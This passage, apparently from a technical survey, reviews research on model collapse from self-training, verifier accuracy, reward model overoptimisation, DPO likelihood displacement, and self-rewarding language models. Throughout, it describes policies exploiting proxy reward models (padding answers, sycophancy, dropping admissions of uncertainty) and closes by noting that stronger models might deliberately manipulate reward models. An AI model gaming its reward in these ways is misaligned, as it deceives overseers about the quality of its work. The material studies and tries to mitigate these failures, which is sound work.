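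Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement is fastest when the replies differ most in score and slows as selection removes those differences. In the limit, only the replies with the highest reward remain, in the proportions they had at the start. A judge that scored all correct answers equally would preserve their variety, apart from chance losses. Tiny differences in score matter little in practice, since a gap of 0.01 takes 500 rounds to have the same effect as a gap of 0.5 has in ten.

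A score can favour some content without anyone intending it. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues scored generated pictures by how confident a classifier was about which of ten kinds of object each picture showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the numbers of each kind became increasingly unequal. A judge that scores conversations about cooking slightly higher than conversations about tax could have a similar effect.

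*Semantic Voting* (2025) describes a self-improvement method that reduced variety in translations and summaries, more in meaning than in wording. The paper argues that this is unlikely to be a serious problem, because developers seldom repeat self-training and can raise the sampling temperature to restore variety. Ten rounds is more than most developers run, but a single run of reinforcement learning with a small β can narrow the output just as much, and a higher temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, including the wrong ones.

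### Mixing in human data

Human data limits the compounding. Suppose half of the training data in each round is human text, in which the two styles of advice are equally common. Then recommendations settle at about 61%, however many rounds follow. If only a tenth is human text, recommendations settle at about 88%, and questions cannot fall below 5% because the human text alone supplies that much.

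Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general version. If every round includes human data, the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> still ends higher than it started, and if the synthetic share is also small enough, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the human data. For choices between two replies and a synthetic share of one third, that limit on the divergence is 0.69 nats. When they mixed real pictures into the classifier experiment in the same proportion, the ten kinds of object stayed about equally common, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

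The drawback of this protection is that human data preserve bad habits as well as good ones. If the less favoured style is wrong, a training mix with a tenth human text will keep some of it in the model indefinitely.

The theory also assumes that whoever does the selecting is honest and has fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from people who deliberately selected bad samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose preferences change along with the model, and identifies this change as another risk.

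### How accurate must a verifier be?

So far the reward has been whatever the chooser prefers. Whether selection improves the model depends on how well that preference tracks quality. Researchers often call a judge that accepts or rejects replies a verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) work out in *Beyond Model Collapse* how good a verifier has to be for questions with two possible answers.

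Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The verifier then keeps (1 − *p*)φ correct answers for every *p*ψ wrong ones. Correct answers are in the majority if

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers learns the right rule below this threshold and the exact opposite above it. Without a verifier, ψ and φ are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%, so the classifier can learn the right rule even from a model that gets most answers wrong. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two rates, so a verifier that keeps 9% and 3% has the same threshold, though the developer needs ten times as many candidates to end up with as much data.

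Real tasks are less clear-cut, but Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with checkable answers. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix (a set of numbers that characterise it), and it got about 20% of them right to within 1%. New models trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original model. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers first, accuracy nearly doubled. An imperfect verifier was worth using as long as it let through no more than about half of the wrong answers.

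Their test on news summaries shows that a better writer is not always a better verifier. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a news dataset, had it summarise every article, and trained new models on the summaries that different verifiers selected. Llama-3, the better summariser, selected about as well as chance. Llama-2 did better by selecting the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, perhaps because these were easier to learn from. By far the best method was to keep the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training on the best eighth by that measure produced a better model than training on human summaries of every article. But this method requires human-written summaries, which a developer short of human data would not have. Such a developer could more realistically check a few hundred replies by hand and estimate φ and ψ before relying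 on a verifier.

A verifier that improves a model at first can make it worse later. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression model whose verifier accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the verifier's own estimate of the truth. In the early rounds, filtering removes random error left over from a small human dataset, and the model improves. Every round also moves the model towards the verifier's estimate, and if the amount of data keeps growing, the model converges to that estimate. A stricter verifier only makes this happen sooner. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve for several rounds, stop, and then get worse.

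Yi and colleagues saw part of this with generated images of handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images produced large improvements over 40 rounds, while weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline. They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with a very small language model. The filtered model improved and then levelled off, while an unfiltered one stayed near its starting score. The summarisation verifier used human reference summaries in every round, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a biased judge. Both results are consistent with the idea that selection adds information to the loop, but only information that the verifier already has.

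### Two models in conversation

*Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test with dialogue. A chat model with 30 billion parameters played a client, and a model with 7 billion parameters from the same family played an agent. The conversations were set in a fantasy world, where a ghost might ask a doctor for a fever remedy or a villager might ask a genie for wealth. Each agent had a workflow of four to seven questions to ask, such as what kind of sword the client wanted and how much they could spend.

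The agent was poor at following its workflow unaided, so the researchers had a language model match each client reply to the answers the workflow expected, and then told the agent which question to ask next. This and other changes to the prompts raised the share of usable conversations from 1–5% to 5–20%. They generated about 9,000 conversations, filtered them in several ways, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the agent on each selection. The client stayed the same.

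A program counted completed steps by comparing the agent's words with the workflow's wording. On 50 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, its counts correlated with theirs at 0.67. Each new agent then held 100 test conversations.

| Conversations used for training | Share kept | Steps completed | Conversations finished | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | – | 2.15 | 26% | 57 |
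| All | 100% | 2.22 | 29% | 47 |
| Random tenth | 10% | 2.15 | 24% | 46 |
| At least five steps completed | 8% | 2.41 | 32% | 47 |
| At least six steps completed | 2% | 2.11 | 22% | 54 |
| Best 5% by share of workflow completed | 5% | 2.54 | 36% | 49 |
| Best 1% by share of workflow completed | 1% | 2.31 | 29% | 55 |

Training on all the conversations hardly helped. The rise from 2.15 to 2.22 steps is smaller than the variation between random subsets, which was about 0.10. Training on the best 5% (roughly 450 conversations) clearly helped, though even this agent completed less than half of a typical workflow. The strictest filters did worse, probably because they left only about 90 to 180 conversations.

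Every trained agent used fewer distinct words than the original. Selection cannot be the main reason, because the agents trained on all the conversations or on a random tenth lost as many words as any of the others. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps to its script has less varied conversations. That may be true of the best-5% agent, but the agent trained on all the conversations lost more words than it did while following the script barely better than before. Training on self-written conversations seems to have caused much of the loss. The agent trained on the best 1% kept nearly all its vocabulary, but it may just have changed less because it had so little to learn from.

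Nine people then rated 100 conversations from five of the agents. Their ratings agreed with the program's ranking of the best-5% agent, which they rated above the others on all but one question. The program also ranked the agent trained on conversations with at least five completed steps well above the original, but the raters found it no better, and sometimes worse, at completing the task and following the workflow. Both filters used the same step-counting program, so a small change in the rule made a large difference. This may be partly because a fixed number of steps favours long workflows. With only 20 conversations per agent, some of the disagreement could also be chance.

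Ulmer and colleagues tried a few times to repeat the whole procedure. The agent improved slightly at first, but training became unstable when too few conversations passed the filter. They did not report these runs in detail, so the experiment is good evidence for one round of filtered self-talk but very weak evidence for several rounds.

### Endless goodbyes

Selecting conversations does not help if they are checked for the wrong fault. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the one Anthropic had used. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own rewritten answers to harmful questions, then trained it with DPO on 5,000 pairs of its replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the less harmful reply in each pair.

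The model became safer, with the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer falling from 71% to 42%. But its average score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades two-turn conversations out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang attributes the lost helpfulness to the model declining some questions. However, most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

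The model had also started to repeat itself at the end of its answers, offering further help and wishing the user a great day with a smiley, over and over. Zhang attributed this to the first stage of training, in which many of the model's rewrites ended in a string of repeated emojis. The model seems to have learned to repeat whatever came at the end. This is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by removing the emojis and training again. The repetition might also explain some of the poor second-turn scores, since a page of goodbyes before a follow-up question could make it harder for the model to answer well.

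GPT-4o could not be expected to catch the problem because it compared replies for harm, and a string of smileys is harmless. Nothing checked the rewrites before the model trained on them. Zhang recommends cleaning them first. A few lines of code to delete repeated emojis would probably have been enough.

Zhang calls the result model collapse. Feng and colleagues use that term whenever a model trained on synthetic data performs worse than the model that generated it. By that definition, the MT-Bench score counts as collapse but the safety score does not. The term can also mean losing rare content over repeated rounds of training, which the experiment does not show because Zhang ran the procedure once and did not measure variety. It is more accurate to say that the model learned a formatting fault from its own data and exaggerated it. Another round of training on those replies might well have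 led to collapse.

Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but trained no larger model for comparison. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) removed the refusal behaviour from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had each one criticise and rewrite its harmful answers. The answers from the two models built on Llama became much less harmful, while those from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, and these two models sometimes suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. The researchers did not train the models on the rewrites, but models of about the same size differed so much that size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

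### Ten generations of filtered text

The best evidence over many rounds comes from a study of plain text, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). It builds on research into how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In laboratory versions of this process, the language becomes simpler and easier to learn, but it stays expressive only if people also have to communicate with it. Guo, Wu and Yiu expected language models to behave similarly, with a filter for useful text taking the place of communication.

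Researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. In each generation a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on all of them, on a random 70%, or on the best 70%. To find the best passages, they had a larger model test whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary kept its meaning.

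One of their main measures was systematicity, or how reliably sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are a systematic pair. In LLaMA-2's unfiltered text, systematicity first rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. It also rose before falling when the researchers started from artificial text with no irregular forms, so the early rise did not come only from losing irregular forms. Random filtering left LLaMA-2's systematicity at 0.33, close to the unfiltered 0.31, while the task-based filter left it at 0.48. The task-filtered text also used a wider range of grammatical constructions. An evaluator from a different model family gave nearly the same result, so the filter was probably not just selecting text that resembled the evaluator's own.

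Filtering slowed some losses but did not stop them. In unfiltered text, the models began to write "wringed" and "goed", and irregular verb forms fell by 43%. In filtered text, they fell by 15%. The filter did not favor irregular forms, because a reader can answer questions about a passage just as well if it says "wringed".

The comparison with random filtering is the most useful part of the study, because it separates the effect of selecting good passages from the effect of having less data. The study's relevance to dialogue is less certain, because the evaluator scored finished passages and never replied to them, and the filter kept 35,000 passages per generation, far more than Ulmer and colleagues had.

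### What to measure, and how much to keep

A filter can protect a quality only if it measures that quality and the candidates still differ in it. In *No Model Required*, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 long documents in each of six rounds and trained on 40 of them. One filter kept the documents in which the model had been most uncertain about its next word. After a single round of training, nearly all the documents had the same uncertainty score, so the filter chose almost at random and did not significantly increase variety. Another filter measured how much each document repeated its own earlier phrases. After six rounds, it had produced a 30% larger vocabulary than random selection.

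Even that filter protected only what it measured. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning fell from 73% to about 65% under every filter. The same paper also cites earlier work in which filtering for grammatical acceptability sped up the loss of variety because it favoured conventional sentences.

Keeping only the best conversations will not remove a fault that nearly all of them share. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that reusing one random seed for every prompt in every round made a model repeat the same phrases, even though a quality filter discarded half of the texts. After three rounds, the share of distinct four-word sequences had fallen from 98% to 15%. When they changed the seed each round, the share ended at 95%. This result is also a reason to check how text was generated in earlier collapse experiments before blaming the training itself.

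A filter for dialogue should therefore measure whether the conversation achieved its purpose, with people checking a sample, and a separate safeguard should preserve variety. A simple one is to select the best conversations within each kind of request instead of across the whole pool. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images of each digit because otherwise the digits that were easiest to draw would have dominated the selection. A developer could do the same with complaints, refunds and technical questions, so that easy requests don't displace hard ones.

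A filter that keeps the best 70% of conversations can make any reply at most 1.4 times as common in one round, while a filter that keeps the best 5% can make it up to 20 times as common. Over ten rounds, those limits grow to about 35 times and 10 trillion times. A strict filter suits a single round in which most conversations are bad, as in the self-talk experiment. For repeated rounds, removing clear failures and keeping most of the rest is safer.

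The absolute number of conversations kept matters too, because a smaller set is more likely to lose something by chance. If a useful phrase occurs in 1% of good conversations, a set of 450 has about a 1% chance of missing it, and a set of 90 has about a 40% chance. A developer who needs a strict filter can compensate by generating more candidates, but if the verifier is weak, this helps only up to a point. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a model trained with a mediocre verifier did best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more, because the extra data taught it the verifier's mistakes.

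## Why does a reward model become unreliable as the model it trains changes?

A reward model learns from one policy's replies, usually those of the SFT model. Reinforcement learning then updates that policy thousands of times while the reward model stays fixed, so the reward model ends up scoring replies from what is effectively a different policy.

Suppose the SFT policy answers cooking questions in 50 to 200 words, and within this range the longer answers are usually better because they leave out fewer steps. A reward model can predict most of the labellers' choices by adding points for length. Training the policy against this reward model makes its answers longer, until they reach 600 words, most of them repetition. No labeller compared answers like these, so the reward model was never trained to penalise them, and their scores keep rising.

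Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and mention seeing it in other experiments. They call it extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A milder effect, regressional Goodhart, occurs even if the policy's replies stay similar to the reward model's training data. If each score is the reply's true quality plus random error, the top-scoring replies tend to be ones with errors that raised their scores. When quality and error vary equally, a reply that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. This shrinks the improvement from selecting high-scoring replies, but it doesn't make the replies worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute an actual fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart.

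More comparisons from the original policy would not fully solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the original policy's replies is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's. The exception is a reward model that can reproduce human judgement exactly. Any simpler model will make some errors, and training does least to correct them on replies that the original policy rarely wrote, which may become common as the policy changes.

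### The overoptimisation curve

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall would take a huge number of human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while also recording the gold model's scores.

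They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* replies and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, with no training at all. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell, along curves that they fitted with

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

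*R* is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. Both depend on the reward model and the method. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.

Suppose that in reinforcement learning α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The gold reward peaks where *d* equals *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, which is about 7.4, or 55 nats of KL divergence. At that point it has risen by 1.48. If training continues to 225 nats, *d* is 15 and the rise is only 15 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 2.71), or 0.88, so about 40% of the improvement has been lost. At 403 nats, all of it has been lost. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to *d*, so it would about double between 55 and 225 nats, and a developer who watched only the proxy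 would see steady progress.

The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* after looking at data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

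More labels helped too, though proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

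where σ is the spread of the gold rewards, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If *pM* is 10,000, any divergence beyond 9.9 nats is useless, and the gain cannot exceed 4.5σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise those limits only to 12.2 nats and 4.9σ.

To test the rule, they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, though log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected among existing replies instead of training a policy, so their KL divergences are not comparable with those in reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. The theory also assumes that the developer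 chooses all the comparisons in advance. It suggests that adding more labels on the old policy's replies will help little, but it does not limit the gain from labelling new replies.

### Errors that are there from the start

Some reward model errors appear even without distribution drift. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, four at or near the state of the art and one older.

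To test for length bias, they wrote three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. Padding should not affect how often a reward model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one. The older model favoured padded answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

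All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right unaided, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models gave the user's answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also depended slightly on whether a reply was typical of one language model rather than others. These correlations averaged about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

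Reinforcement learning can turn a small bias in the reward model into a strong tendency in the policy. Under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, an undeserved reward advantage of 0.3 points multiplies a reply's odds by about 20. Training against any of these reward models would reward a policy for no longer admitting uncertainty, whether or not its answers improved.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They run the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer, and average the differences in its internal activations to get a direction for that feature. They then remove the part of each reply's activations that lies along that direction before the model computes a score. The correction reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and in several models a bias towards answers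 in certain positions in a list. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction did not work for sycophancy. Any correction that lowered a reward model's scores for agreeing with mistaken users also lowered its scores for agreeing with correct ones, or had some other drawback. The researchers consider the style bias equally hard to correct. They also tested the length correction only by picking the best of 64 ready-made replies, where accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Training gives a policy many more chances to exploit whatever bias remains, and nobody has yet shown that the correction works during training.

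### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's current replies, retrain the reward model, and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is β*d* log *k* higher than with one round. In the example at 225 nats, a second round would add 2.1 points, a third 1.2 and a fourth 0.9. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up.

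Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such rounds and found that the result depends heavily on what the developer carries over from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model on them. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds, and one with four.

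They compared training the reward model on the latest round's preference pairs only, on all the pairs so far, and on a mixed sample of constant size. To isolate the effect, they restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats, falling below its starting level. By the fourth round, all three methods kept it positive even at large distances. Pooling all the pairs gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest pairs alone, and it made little difference whether the sample covered every instruction.

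Some of the advantage of pooling must come from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had only 1,000, fewer than Gao and colleagues found reward models need to begin learning much. No reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so the experiment cannot separate the value of more labels from the value of newer ones. But newer labels do seem to help by themselves, because the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did far better than the first-round model, which had the same number.

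Pooling probably also helps because a policy that restarts from the SFT model will again produce replies like the early ones before it produces replies like the later ones, and the pooled pairs cover both. Old preference pairs are also safer to keep than old training replies, because when a bad early reply is marked as the worse of two, the reward model learns to score it low.

The choice of starting policy mattered just as much. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training overoptimised again in the second round, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A compromise, which started each round partway between the previous round's starting and finishing weights, improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had gone badly wrong did not recover. Part of the reason is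 that long optimisation had left the policy with little variety in its replies, and even a good reward model can't reinforce replies that the policy no longer produces.

These results complicate the estimate by Gao and colleagues, which describes a policy that continues from round to round, the worst option here. The comparison is not quite fair, because their formula assumes short rounds and Wolf and colleagues trained each policy well past its peak. A developer who stopped earlier might be able to continue from the last policy safely. Restarting is better for a developer who doesn't know where the peak is, although it loses what the previous policy learned, except for what the labels preserve.

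For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round regardless of the researchers' choices, and the distributions of proxy and gold scores still diverged at large distances.

Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of their benefit by reweighting the original pairs. They retrained the reward model with more weight on pairs whose replies the current policy was more likely to write. In theory, this makes the old dataset behave like one collected from the current policy. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

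The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. The raw weights vary widely, so the researchers flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001. A pair that had become 22,000 times as likely then counted only about 1% more than one whose probability had not changed. They also replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the latest policy at each stage. In a separate run with one seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a gain in true reward from another way of adapting an old reward model to the current policy's replies, so the general idea has some independent support.

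### Stale pairs in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, but its fixed preference pairs can go out of date. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that these pairs often come from other models. As the policy changes, it stops writing replies like those in the pairs, and the loss contains no direct information about the new replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods.

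Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, directly measured how much stale pairs harm performance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the latest version of the model wrote new pairs. For chat, a fixed reward model chose the best and worst of several replies, and for mathematics, a program checked the answers. The chat column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

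| When the model wrote new pairs | Chat win rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Once, before training | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | – |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Old pairs were much better than none, but they gave less than half of the possible improvement in chat. Pairs delayed by ten steps worked almost as well as fresh ones.

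Fresh pairs do not improve the reward model, however. The reward model for chat stayed the same throughout, and replies grew longer because it gave longer replies higher scores. The researchers therefore chose the saved version of the model with the best length-adjusted score. The model trained with fresh pairs on chat alone tripled its chat win rate, but its score on the mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the researchers trained on both kinds of task together, mathematics accuracy reached 57.3%, so adding a reward that a program can check may protect abilities that the reward model does not measure.

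DPO can also make the preferred replies less likely, because its loss depends only on how the preferred reply's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If training halves the probability of the preferred reply and cuts that of the rejected reply to a hundredth of its original value, then with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair, which nobody has judged.

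*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good replies, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to replies with the opposite meaning. The paper shows that the catastrophic kind can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-word answers. One known cause is that the two replies are similar, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on data the model had not trained on. The fall also tends to continue once it starts. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred replies that lost probability in the first pass over the data lost more in each of the next three.

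Fresh pairs may help here too. When Lanchantin and colleagues regularly refreshed the pairs in mathematics training, they saw no substantial fall in the probability of the preferred replies. This makes sense, because the current model was reasonably likely to write any reply newly sampled from it.

### High ranking accuracy and broken text

In an extreme case, a model can rank replies almost perfectly while losing the ability to write them. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (*ECHO*, October 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four replies about driving, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the model put the best reply first 99.5% of the time, but 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, mostly endless repetition of the fragment "textt". They repeated the training with 17 base-model lineages, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and generation collapsed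 in 14 of them.

The researchers traced the collapse to a shift in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes the next word's probabilities at each point in a text. Training shifted these states by nearly the same amount for good and bad replies. In the four collapsed models they examined this way, the shift cut the log-probability of both kinds of reply by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by no more than 2.7. The loss depends only on this gap, so it barely constrained the shift. As the shift grew, it raised one token's probability above all the others.

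The evidence that the shift caused the collapse is strong. Adding it to an untrained model made that model collapse too, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Cancelling half of its effect on the output of the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to zero.

The figure of 14 out of 17 comes from a loss that averages over tokens and keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 nats per token, so the figure does not apply to standard DPO, which stops at about 0.3. In a comparison on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, DPO produced a similar but smaller shift, and its text did not collapse even with three times the usual training. SimPO, a popular variant that stops at about 2.4 nats, collapsed with that much training when the researchers updated all of the model's weights. *ECHO* also provides little evidence about staleness,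 because every run used fixed pairs.

Its most useful finding for ordinary preference training comes from 17 UltraFeedback runs with Llama-2. The better a model ranked unseen pairs, the less often two outside reward models scored its writing above the base model's, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. Some of these runs used the aggressive losses, which probably strengthens the correlation. Even so, ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't show whether a model writes well, because it measures how the model scores text that someone else wrote.

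### KL penalties and ensembles

The KL penalty is the easiest safeguard to apply. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It made the gold reward level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If this holds in general, the penalty helps only if the developer sets its strength well, which requires some knowledge of where the gold reward peaks.

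Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to make the reward more conservative. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

Suppose four of the five reward models score a padded reply 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0, the fifth scores it 0.4, and all five score a plain reply 1.5. The padded reply has the higher average, 1.68 to 1.5. The plain reply ranks higher if the developer compares lowest scores, 1.5 to 0.4. It also ranks higher if the developer subtracts half the variance of the five scores from the average, which lowers the padded reply to 1.47 and leaves the plain reply at 1.5. Averaging alone still lets a policy exploit an error that most of the models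 share, or a very large error in one of them.

The experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model that Wolf and colleagues later used. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 replies, neither cautious method led to overoptimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation without preventing it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

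That is good evidence for combining the two safeguards, though the ensemble's five members all started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. If those labels favour flattery, all five will probably score it highly, leaving no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble protects best against errors that differ between training runs.

Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds, and also averaged those models' weights into a single network, which takes less compute to run. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method did much better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the ensembles did nearly as well as pooled data by the fourth round. Weight averaging has the weakest support of the safeguards discussed here, but this was a hard test for it because the models being averaged had learned from quite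 different replies.

The exact ranking of methods may not hold for larger reward models. Ensembles became much more competitive when the reward model grew from 70 to 160 million parameters, and the reward models that developers use in practice are often fifty times larger than that. At those sizes, newer comparisons probably still help and badly overoptimised policies are probably still hard to repair, because both findings follow from the mechanism, not from a particular model size. But the evidence for both comes from single replies to instructions. In a long conversation, a changed policy also changes what the user says next, which takes the reward model further from its training data.

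A larger limitation is that the labels are simulated. Random flips tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but people's mistakes often favour the same kinds of answer, such as confident or agreeable ones. Fresh labels cannot correct a preference that the labellers have, and more rounds would only reproduce it more closely. The gold model is also a neural network with its own training distribution, so its scores may be unreliable too at 200 nats from the starting policy. The true decline could then begin earlier than the curves show.

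Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that can.

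## What happens when a model grades its own replies?

A separate reward model goes out of date because it stays fixed while the policy changes. Developers can avoid this by having the policy grade its own replies, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. This also saves the cost of fresh labels. But a policy and a judge with the same weights have the same gaps in knowledge, so training may reinforce mistakes the model cannot recognise.

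### The self-rewarding procedure

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, developed the best-known version of this method with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that had not been trained as an assistant. They started with human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They trained the model to answer using 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human replies, and to grade using 1,630 further examples. The Open Assistant data includes rankings of the replies but no explanations for them, so the researchers had a fine-tuned model write a justification and a score for each reply. They kept only the evaluations that agreed with the human order.

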